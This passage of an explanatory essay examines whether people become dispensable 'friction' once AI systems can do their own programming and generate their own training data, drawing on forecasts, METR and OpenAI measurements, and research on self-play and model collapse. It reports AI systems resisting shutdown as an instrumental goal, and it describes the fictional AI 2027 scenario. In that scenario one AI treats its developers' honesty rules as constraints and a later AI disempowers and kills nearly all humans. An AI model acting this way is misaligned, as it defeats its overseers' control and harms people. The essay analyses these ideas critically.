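# Whether people become friction once AI systems can program and gather data without them

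## What does it mean to call people friction?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people. Engineers write and check the software that trains them, people produce much of the text and many of the worked examples they learn from, and other people build the chips, run the power stations and fix what breaks. AI systems have begun to do parts of this work, especially the programming, and writers disagree about what would happen if AI did all of it. Some expect people to become a hindrance that the machines or their owners will want to remove. Others expect people and machines together to keep achieving more than machines alone.

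Michael Fumento, an attorney and science journalist, stated the first view bluntly in January 2026. Near the end of a RealClearMarkets column about AI systems that resist shutdown, he argued that a useful machine need not defer to anyone. He wrote that utility "requires removal of friction. And friction is what we are."

Fumento denies that this is a forecast of extinction, though it sounds like one. "I am not predicting extinction," he wrote a few lines earlier, adding that he sees no obvious use in exterminating people and that if an AI system ever designs something to wipe them out, humans will have told it to. Yet he opens with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills all but one of the crew because, on Fumento's reading, they threatened the mission. By the end he imagines an AI that governs the world, perhaps better than people have. The column's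 "removal" therefore covers both killing people and merely ruling them.

### The argument in steps

Fumento leaves most of the reasoning implicit. Here it is in full, with a step about training data (step 2) that he does not discuss:

1. AI systems stop needing human programmers.
2. They stop needing data from humans.
3. From then on, people add delay and error to the work, and no benefit.
4. Whatever slows a system down faces removal.
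5. So people face removal.

For step 1, Fumento relies on a list he got from ChatGPT. According to the list, before 2034 AI systems will write their own training pipelines (the software that turns data into a working model), redesign their own architectures and keep improving "without needing human engineers". He gives no data or reasoning behind the list, so it does little to support the premise. Even if steps 1 and 2 are both true, the conclusion doesn't follow, for several reasons.

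The most obvious omission is physical production. Software runs on chips, which are made in factories that need ore, electricity and repair. Fumento partly concedes this when he calls fully autonomous manufacturing "less certain within a decade", though he thinks partial autonomy would be enough to set off runaway improvement. Even if he is right, a system that designs its own chips but relies on people to make them has a strong reason to keep those people around. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) names the missing condition in its title and defines it as an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. The writer Timothy B. Lee, who debated the question with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen.

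Step 3 claims both that people contribute nothing and that their presence gets in the way. Mohamed El Louadi and Emna Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, combine the two claims when they imagine a superintelligence treating humanity as a "negligible, even counterproductive, variable". A superintelligence would have no need to remove people who were merely negligible. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane stipulate that humans would account for 0.0001% of all problem-solving capacity once machines reach the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000. Even if that figure were a measurement, it would show only that people add little, not whether they get in the way. They think that if AI does displace humanity, gradual obsolescence is more likely than destruction.

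Fumento writes that "Obstacles are removed" without saying who removes them. He argues that a switched-off machine achieves nothing, so avoiding shutdown becomes an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues because it helps with some other goal. This would make an AI system the remover, but it would give the system a reason to remove only the people who can switch it off or otherwise interfere, who are a small part of humanity. The remover could just as well be a company cutting its payroll, a government, or a small group of people with a great many machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". In that case, some humans might remove others. These possible removers have different motives and face different obstacles, so evidence about one of them is weak evidence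 about the rest.

### Three senses of "removed"

If people are friction, "removing" them could mean three things. A person can be removed from a process, as when a bank stops asking a clerk to approve each loan. People can be removed from control when they lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which is usually called disempowerment. And they can be removed from existence, because something kills them or leaves them to die.

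In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, people give up control, then become redundant, and finally become an obstacle. In 2028, American generals overcome their discomfort at "taking humans out of the loop" and hand more of the military to an AI system called Agent-5. By late 2029, leaders and managers still turn up for work, but they perform "a charade" of doing their jobs while AI systems make the decisions. In mid-2030, the AI system then in charge finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and kills nearly all of them.

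By 2030 hardly anyone in the story is slowing down an approval or introducing errors into code, because the machines have long since stopped waiting for people. But people still have land, and the machines want it because the robot economy has filled its own zones and much of the ocean. So although the story includes all three kinds of removal, the motive for the killing in its last step has nothing to do with steps 1 to 3.

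The three can also occur separately. Earlier in the same story, Agent-5 directs human labourers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them how to build each part of a factory. Those people have very little control but are still useful. The reverse is more familiar. A factory owner who automates the assembly line and never returns to it is no longer part of the process but still controls it. *AI 2027* is a scenario; it says that many other branches were explored and disclaims any attachment to this one, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. It does show how much extra argument it takes to get from "people no longer do this job" to "people are dead".

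### Friction depends on the goal

Economists call an input a complement if it makes another input more productive, as a driver does for a truck, and a substitute if it can take the other's place. A self-driving system is a substitute for the driver and a complement to the truck. One machine can also be both to the same person. A program that drafts contracts replaces a lawyer's drafting, but it may make each hour the lawyer spends checking more valuable, because there are more contracts to check. Fumento is an example, since he says his own work would take "vastly more time" without generative AI.

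Friction here means anything that makes a given goal slower or more expensive to reach, so whether a person is friction depends on the goal. In a hospital where software proposes drug doses and a pharmacist approves each one, the pharmacist is friction if the goal is to fill as many prescriptions per hour as possible. If the goal is for patients to get the right dose, the same check is part of what the hospital is there to provide, at least as long as it catches errors that the software misses.

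People and machines may therefore disagree about who is friction because they have different goals. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the developers want a research system that is both capable and honest, but their training mostly rewards success at tasks. The resulting system, Agent-4 (the predecessor of Agent-5), treats everything other than finishing tasks and advancing AI research as an "annoying constraint", much as a chief executive might treat regulations. The honesty rules are part of the developers' goal but an obstacle to Agent-4's. More generally, the claim that people are friction is incomplete until someone says what the goal is and whose it is.

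It also matters whether the goal refers to people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that humans will eventually be "worse than useless" at a wide range of tasks, but she means tasks with physical outcomes that an alien could judge, such as mining ore, generating energy or sending something into space. An alien would find it harder to judge whether the residents of a nursing home feel well looked after. Somebody has to ask the residents. Their opinion is part of what defines success, but that is a weaker position than being needed for the work, because they may be no help in achieving it.

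### The removal test

Once the goal is fixed, it should in principle be possible to measure whether people help. In 2026 Cotra proposed asking how much output in a line of work would fall if the people vanished and the machines carried on alone. In every major sector, she writes, the answer has always been 100%. Without farm workers, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. If the machines vanished instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements here, and each produces little without the other.

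Cotra then names three points on the way to full automation. At *adequacy*, machines alone can produce something, however slowly. At *parity*, losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output. Her example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner now does best by deferring to the program on every move.

An invented firm makes the differences easier to see. People and machines together make 100 units a week, and people alone make 10, so losing the machines always costs the firm 90% of its output. What losing the people would cost depends on how much the machines can make alone:

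| Machines alone make | Effect of removing the people | Latest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | output falls by 100% | none |
| 5 units | output falls by 95% | adequacy |
| 60 units | output falls by 40% | parity |
| 80 units | output falls by 20% | parity |
| 110 units | output rises by 10% | supremacy |

If output is the goal, the people are friction only in the bottom row. At 60 units, the machines matter more than the people, but the firm would still be foolish to send everyone home.

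Parity is a low bar because it compares the machines alone with the people alone. This firm passes it once its machines can make 11 units, even though losing the people would still cut production by 89%. Supremacy compares the machines alone with the two together, so the machines must make more than 100 units. Between these thresholds, the machines matter more than the people, but people still help. Cotra's threshold for "full automation" of AI research also falls in this range. She would apply the term once the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. The firm in the table would meet that standard at 80 units. People could therefore still add a good deal after AI research was fully automated in this sense.

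Because people are paid, they can become friction for profit somewhat before they become friction for output. If the machines alone made 98 units a week, the people would be adding two, and an owner who cares about profit would let them go if their pay came to more than those two units were worth. Cotra allows for this by counting the overhead of dealing with humans, down to the cost of their food.

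By this measure, one of Fumento's own images counts against his argument. "Give such a system a Demis Hassabis and you have a rocket engine," he writes of self-improving AI, referring to the head of Google DeepMind. Without Hassabis, the machine still "optimizes its own evolution". Such a system can run alone but runs much better with a gifted person, so it has reached adequacy and perhaps parity. Hassabis is a complement to it, and step 3 of the argument is therefore false, at least for people like him.

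One weakness of the test is that nobody is likely to run it when it would be most informative. As Cotra points out, no company would hand its research over to machines when they could only just cope, so AI systems may reach adequacy without anyone noticing. In 2026 she thought that AI agents left alone with AI research would get badly stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, though she would not have been wholly shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. No one has run the test, but she guessed that adequacy in AI research would come within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within one more.

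The test's other weakness is that it only considers removing everyone. If the firm's output rises from 100 to 110 when everybody leaves, the people were friction in their existing arrangement, but having one person look in for a few minutes a day might have raised output to 120. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a possible example. In its trials on large software engineering (SWE) projects, AI systems completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work with little human help after an hour or two of initial guidance. The researcher who ran the trials still expected "pretty large returns" from having a person spend 15 minutes giving tips every so often, for instance once a day, because the systems made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. This is an impression from a handful of runs on early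 2026 models, without a measured comparison, and the same researcher found the systems not especially good at taking advice. Step 3 still has to rule out cases like this, where a person who does almost none of the work can be well worth having.

### Samuel Butler's machines

The question of how machines would treat the people they depend on is much older than the computer. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the English writer Samuel Butler got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, and began writing about it for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel, that he had enlarged the piece for another paper in 1865. When The Press reprinted the letter in 1935, its editors identified it as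 the origin of the novel's chapters called "The Book of the Machines".

Butler takes machines to be a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than animals or plants, and expects them to become the superior race. People will then be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thinks this may not be so bad. "The machines will treat us kindly", he reasons, because they will need people to feed them, repair them, turn their dead into new machines and, above all, help them reproduce. Without people, the machines would be at least as badly off as Britain would be without its animals.

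In present-day terms, Butler's people have lost control but remain complements to the machines. They are treated well only because the machines need them, and Butler wavers on how long that need will last. He writes that the machines' reproduction "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he allows that they may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction". People would then be working to end the dependence that protects them. Need is also weak protection. Farmers need sheep and still kill them for food, and Butler's only answer is that machines cannot eat people. A machine that needs human labour has a reason to keep its workers alive and able to work, but that is not a reason to be kind to them or to keep anyone else alive.

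Butler doesn't seem to have found his own reassurance convincing. The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against all machines, without exception. He adds that if people reply that this is impossible, they only prove that their servitude has already begun.

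## Can AI systems write and improve software without people?

Butler expected machines to keep needing people because people had to build the next generation. For AI systems, much of that building is programming, and step 1 of Fumento's argument is that the machines will take it over. But "programming" covers at least four jobs. Suppose a team at an AI company wants its model to make fewer mistakes when it reads charts. Someone has to decide that charts are worth a month's effort and pick an idea to try. Someone has to write the code, and someone has to run the experiments, which includes finding out why one of them crashed overnight. Then someone has to judge whether the new model reads charts better or only does better on the test.

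By late 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) were writing and running a great deal of the code but making very few of the decisions. They judge results well when an automatic test can determine the answer. The few studies of harder judgments mostly find them weak.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) classifies the work that agents do for OpenAI's own researchers. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more experiment monitoring and technical troubleshooting, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of their output. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them and worked on improving its systems instead.

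OpenAI announced in the same report that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a model. The company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is also meant to work under human supervision.

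### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the times they don't have. They then give the same tasks to AI models and fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, though it may finish them in far less time.

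In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

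The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always make tasks harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take thirty. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours.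 The best models are now well past that range, so the finding affects estimates of their past progress more than estimates of their current progress.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody will check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026 by a METR staff member, reports how Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 did on 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. If an agent succeeds half the time, someone or something has to check which attempts worked. Automatic tests can do that for a good deal of software, but no such tests exist for much of the work inside an AI laboratory.

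### Agents on real research tasks

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' requests are a useful check on METR's, since nobody chose those requests for being easy to score. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks without any human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
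|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' unaided success rates differ widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Writing code to pass a test is evidently easier for agents than writing code that has to work inside a large company's existing systems.

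The improvement since March might not all be due to better models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The models have improved more than the table suggests if researchers now assign harder work, and less if researchers have learned to avoid requests that fail.

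Either way, these rates are far below what METR's horizons would suggest. The writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by comparing the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's horizons come to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

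Those ratios probably exaggerate the agents' weakness. Some requests in a real laboratory are impossible as stated, because the data is missing or the idea cannot work. If that is true of more than one request in five, no person could reach 80% either. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has released less data, is far ahead. But even a gap a tenth as large would mean that METR's tasks are much tidier than a researcher's daily work.

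### Choosing and judging

Two results from August 2026 show the difference between carrying out research and judging it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. The agents had to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They came up with methods as well as testing them, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each failure was already well understood and came with a measure, so an agent could try something, look at the score and try again. People had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

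*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task with no score to work toward. The models saw 92 pairs of safety research proposals and chose the better one in each pair, and their answers were compared with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. On 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 right answers, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, so this is weak evidence that even the best model had any ability at the task. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, even though models had become much better at coding in the meantime.

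People match the experts' labels only 77% of the time, which suggests that the labels are partly opinion and that some of a model's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Nobody knows yet which of the proposals would have succeeded, so *TASTE* measures whether models share experts' taste rather than whether they can identify successful proposals.

METR's own tests of judgment are only slightly more encouraging. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none good enough to use, though METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and had rated every model a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly models are improving at them.

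Judgment has probably improved more slowly than coding, because laboratories can train a model most easily on work that a computer can mark. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, is consistent with this. The three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Poor judgment would matter most if AI systems were working alone. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated researchers confined to a data centre could not tell real improvement from better test scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed's best example is SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to make changes to real software projects. Reed writes that the people who maintain those projects would have rejected almost half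 of the submissions that automatic graders accepted. A laboratory that relied on such a grader could appear to make progress for some time before anyone outside noticed that little had changed. Reed's conclusion that this will hold back superintelligence is more speculative, and Reed warns readers that the essay makes "bombastic claims". Automated researchers might also learn to build better tests, though the unusable evaluations that METR collected suggest they are not yet good at it.

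### What would happen if the researchers left?

Laboratories often report how much of their code AI writes, but a high share doesn't show that they could do without programmers. Compilers, the programs that turn programmers' instructions into the binary code a chip can run, have produced nearly all binary code for decades, and programmers moved on to deciding what the compiler should translate. OpenAI calls the amount of code its teams generate easy to measure but "hard to interpret", because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

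Cotra's threshold for full automation is the more useful test. AI research would meet it if losing the whole technical staff slowed the work by less than 25%. She used to think that agents left alone would soon get stuck, which implied that AI research was far from this threshold.

Since then, METR has examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the company was making progress at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it growing. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that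 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes a much larger boost to researchers. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements that use that power more efficiently. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software research has to go three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.

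Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two inputs matter equally:

pace of software research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays fixed, doing research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times the labour because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff, when asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

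The tenfold figure describes people working with agents, and it can't be split into one part human and nine parts machine. Cotra compares the speedup to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and in that comparison all ten days of work depend on the researcher. The figure therefore doesn't show that removing the staff would remove only a tenth of the labour. If it would, the formula would give a slowdown of only 5%, since √0.9 is about 0.95, and Anthropic would already be far past Cotra's threshold.

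In a survey in the November report, OpenAI's researchers answered a question closer to the removal test. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the coding agents. Losing the agents would therefore presumably hurt less than losing the whole team, which puts OpenAI short of parity, the stage at which the machines matter more than the people. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may be reluctant to rate themselves as less important than their tools.

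The newer results weaken Cotra's view that agents left alone would get stuck. Agents now finish much longer tasks, and they fix many of the broken experiments that used to need an engineer. But a month of research is a long chain of tasks, each of which depends on the one before. If agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, the chance of getting five in a row right is about one in 200. The true odds are better because agents can notice a failure and try again. How much better depends on whether they can tell that something has failed, and they are worst at judging results without a score. According to OpenAI's September figures, a person still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

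So step 1 of the argument is not true yet. In November OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. It is much less clear how long that will last. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's Claude models lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the methods that worked for coding will also work for choosing and judging, and *TASTE* and its rerun give little sign of that so far. On the other hand, if Cotra's tenfold figure is roughly right, the work researchers still do without much help from AI took at most about a tenth of their time before the agents arrived. AI systems would then be missing only a small part of the job, even if research would stall without it.

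## Can AI systems learn without new human data?

An AI system that could do all of its own research would still need data to learn from. People have supplied most of that data so far, and step 2 of the argument is that machines will stop needing people to supply it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of data.

People supply AI systems with a record of what they know, in textbooks, code, photographs and forum arguments. They also judge quality, as when a chemist marks a model's answer wrong, and express what they want, such as whether a patient would accept more pain in exchange for a clearer head. A single rating can reflect both quality and preference, since a person may dislike an answer because it is false or because it is rude. An AI system can check the chemist's judgment by running the reaction, but it can't learn the patient's preference that way.

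### Learning from a program that checks answers

The best-known machines that learned without human examples played board games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself instead of studying human games, and AlphaZero soon did the same with chess. The rules determined who had won each game, and the systems used the results to improve their play. *LongZero* (2026), which applies the idea to questions about long documents, traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero. People still supplied the rules of these games, which was enough in Go because the rules settle any finished game without effort or dispute.

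Computer code has a similar referee, since anyone can run a program and see what it does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to let a language model set its own exercises:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it. A Python interpreter, the software that runs code written in the Python language, records the output. It rejects programs that crash or that give different outputs when run twice.
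2. The training software hides the program, the input or the output, and the model tries to work out the missing part.
3. The interpreter checks the answer, which scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well, both in solving exercises and in setting them.

The model gets no reward for setting an exercise that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus its success rate, so an exercise it solves in a quarter of its attempts gives a reward of 0.75. This encourages the model to set exercises that are hard but not impossible, and they get harder as it improves.

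A model with seven billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 without any human-written exercises. The best model of the same size trained on human-curated problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, though, the self-taught model scored 39.1, while a model trained on 484,000 curated problems scored 45.8.

"Zero data" describes only the last stage of this training. The model had already learned from an enormous body of text before it generated its first exercise. The quality of the base model mattered, since a weaker one, Llama 3.1, gained only 3.2 points from the same method. People also chose the interpreter as the checker, wrote the prompts and decided which kinds of puzzle to use. But the text already existed and a few researchers made the other choices, so the method needed very little new human data.

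### When the model marks its own work

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without the interpreter as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. They keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree for the training set, since the rest are probably too easy or too confused to learn from.

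After three rounds, a four-billion-parameter model had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder, the share of majority-vote labels that matched GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% to 63%. The model got worse in the fourth round, and the smallest model that Huang and colleagues tried began to decline after just one.

A year later, *Learning What to Practice* (2026) kept the loop going for longer by adding a memory of past errors and a stricter filter on the model's confidence. Without these changes, the share of correct labels fell from 83% to 65% in five rounds. The changes raised the final figure to 75%. They also moved the peak in test scores from round three to round five, but scores still fell afterwards.

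Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. In *R-Zero*, the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were still right, whereas the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output is itself harmful. They also found that human labels complemented the model's own data. A model that trained first on its own questions and then on human-labelled ones scored 2.35 points higher than a model that used only the human labels.

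Other researchers have extended self-made exercises beyond text puzzles. *MM-Zero* (2026) has a model write code that draws pictures and then answer questions about them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information, and they match or beat models trained on curated questions. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver, which could in principle cover work with no single right answer, but the judge and solver may share the same mistakes. When Huang and colleagues had a single model both set and solve the questions, 63% of its first-round labels were right, compared with 71% for two separate models. They say their method still cannot handle creative writing and dialogue because those tasks provide no way to determine which answer is correct.

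### Model collapse

The damage that Huang and colleagues suspected is known as model collapse. Companies train models on text from the web, and a growing share of that text comes from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested where this could lead. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each short block of text from those articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on the artificial text, used its output to train another, and continued to a ninth generation.

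They measured perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on artificial text alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose one article in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model generates 10,000 articles to train the next. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, which would leave the next model with nothing to learn about it from. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

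Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw their old data away. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, and they analysed the mathematics of a much simpler case, in which each round fits a linear equation to the previous round's outputs. The results depended on what each new model trained on:

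| Training data in each round | Error in the linear case | Error in small language models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | grows in proportion to the number of rounds | rises |
| Only the last model's output, but more of it each time | grows ever more slowly, without limit | rises more slowly |
| The original data plus every model's output | stays below a fixed limit | stays level or falls |

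In the last row, the error that round *i* adds shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65. In the middle row, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/*i*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. More data is therefore not enough if none of it comes from outside the loop. Even when the original data was kept, the error in an image model still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

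GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. A fixed body of data from outside the loop protected the later models, and people didn't have to write it. An archive of old human writing would work just as well, as would instrument measurements for many subjects. Model collapse is therefore a stronger reason to keep existing human data than to collect more, except about things that have changed since people wrote the archive.

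Few researchers dispute that training on synthetic data alone leads to collapse, and *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites several results showing this. Researchers still disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data, partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other, which included Schaeffer, took it as evidence that collapse was avoidable because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forms are easy to avoid in practice but that losing rare cases is a real threat.

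Some theorists are more worried. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a collapse.

Experiments closer to commercial practice have found less harm from synthetic data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, mostly at Meta. On large datasets, a mixture of one-third machine-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary text, and machine-written textbooks alone were clearly worse. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that even a trace of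 synthetic data does serious harm. But the experiment covered only one generation, and the rephrased text drew its content from existing pages.

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) calculated how much outside data would guarantee stability over many generations. The amount is larger than earlier work had implied, and it depends on the rarest thing the model has to remember. If that has a probability of one in 1,000, their guarantee requires well over 1,000 outside examples for every synthetic one at a standard sampling setting. Kang and colleagues got good results with two outside examples per synthetic one. The results are compatible because the theorem gives a sufficient amount and doesn't show that less would fail.

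Most of this theory also assumes that models train on unfiltered synthetic text. A checker that removes wrong answers adds information from outside the model, which is why *Absolute Zero* differs so much from the jackrabbit example. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on the checked part of a synthetic dataset worked much better than training on unchecked data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset. Step 2 is therefore closest to true in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked easily and reliably.

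### What laboratories still buy from people

Elsewhere, AI companies pay people to provide judgments that no program can. The older market is made up of platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people label images or rate answers in tasks that can take seconds. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these workers now use language models to finish faster, so a laboratory that pays for human judgment may receive a model's output instead. Higher pay usually increases effort, but Santy and colleagues doubt that money alone will fix the problem. They cite an experiment in which preschool children who liked drawing chose to draw less after receiving a promised reward. That is weak evidence about how a well-paid chemist would behave. Their better example is Wikipedia, whose unpaid editors produce some of the most valuable data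 available.

Newer spending goes to training environments, which are simulated work tasks with a score at the end. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds them, as saying that one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed's explanation for this slow, expensive work is that hardly anyone has recorded how most jobs are done. Programmers published their code on sites such as GitHub, but there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up funding), only advice about it. Reed compares learning from advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

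This spending could mean that AI will always need experts, or that experts are finishing copying their skills into machines. The amount doesn't settle the question, because a laboratory would pay heavily in either case. The environments themselves are better evidence. An environment can train every later model, so nobody has to build it twice. Building one is also largely programming, which agents already do well, and *Absolute Zero* shows that a model can invent its own exercises once it has a checker. For skills with a clear measure of success, the engineer's week looks like a late stage of copying those skills into machines.

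The market could keep going because stronger models will attempt harder work and fail in new ways. Somebody has to notice those failures and decide what success would have been, and models are still weak at that kind of judgment. The market could also keep going because some answers go out of date. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort, and even a good answer could become wrong once the other side adapts. But the missing information is mostly about the world, and test flights and battlefield results would supply it whether or not a person wrote them down.

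### Information about what people want

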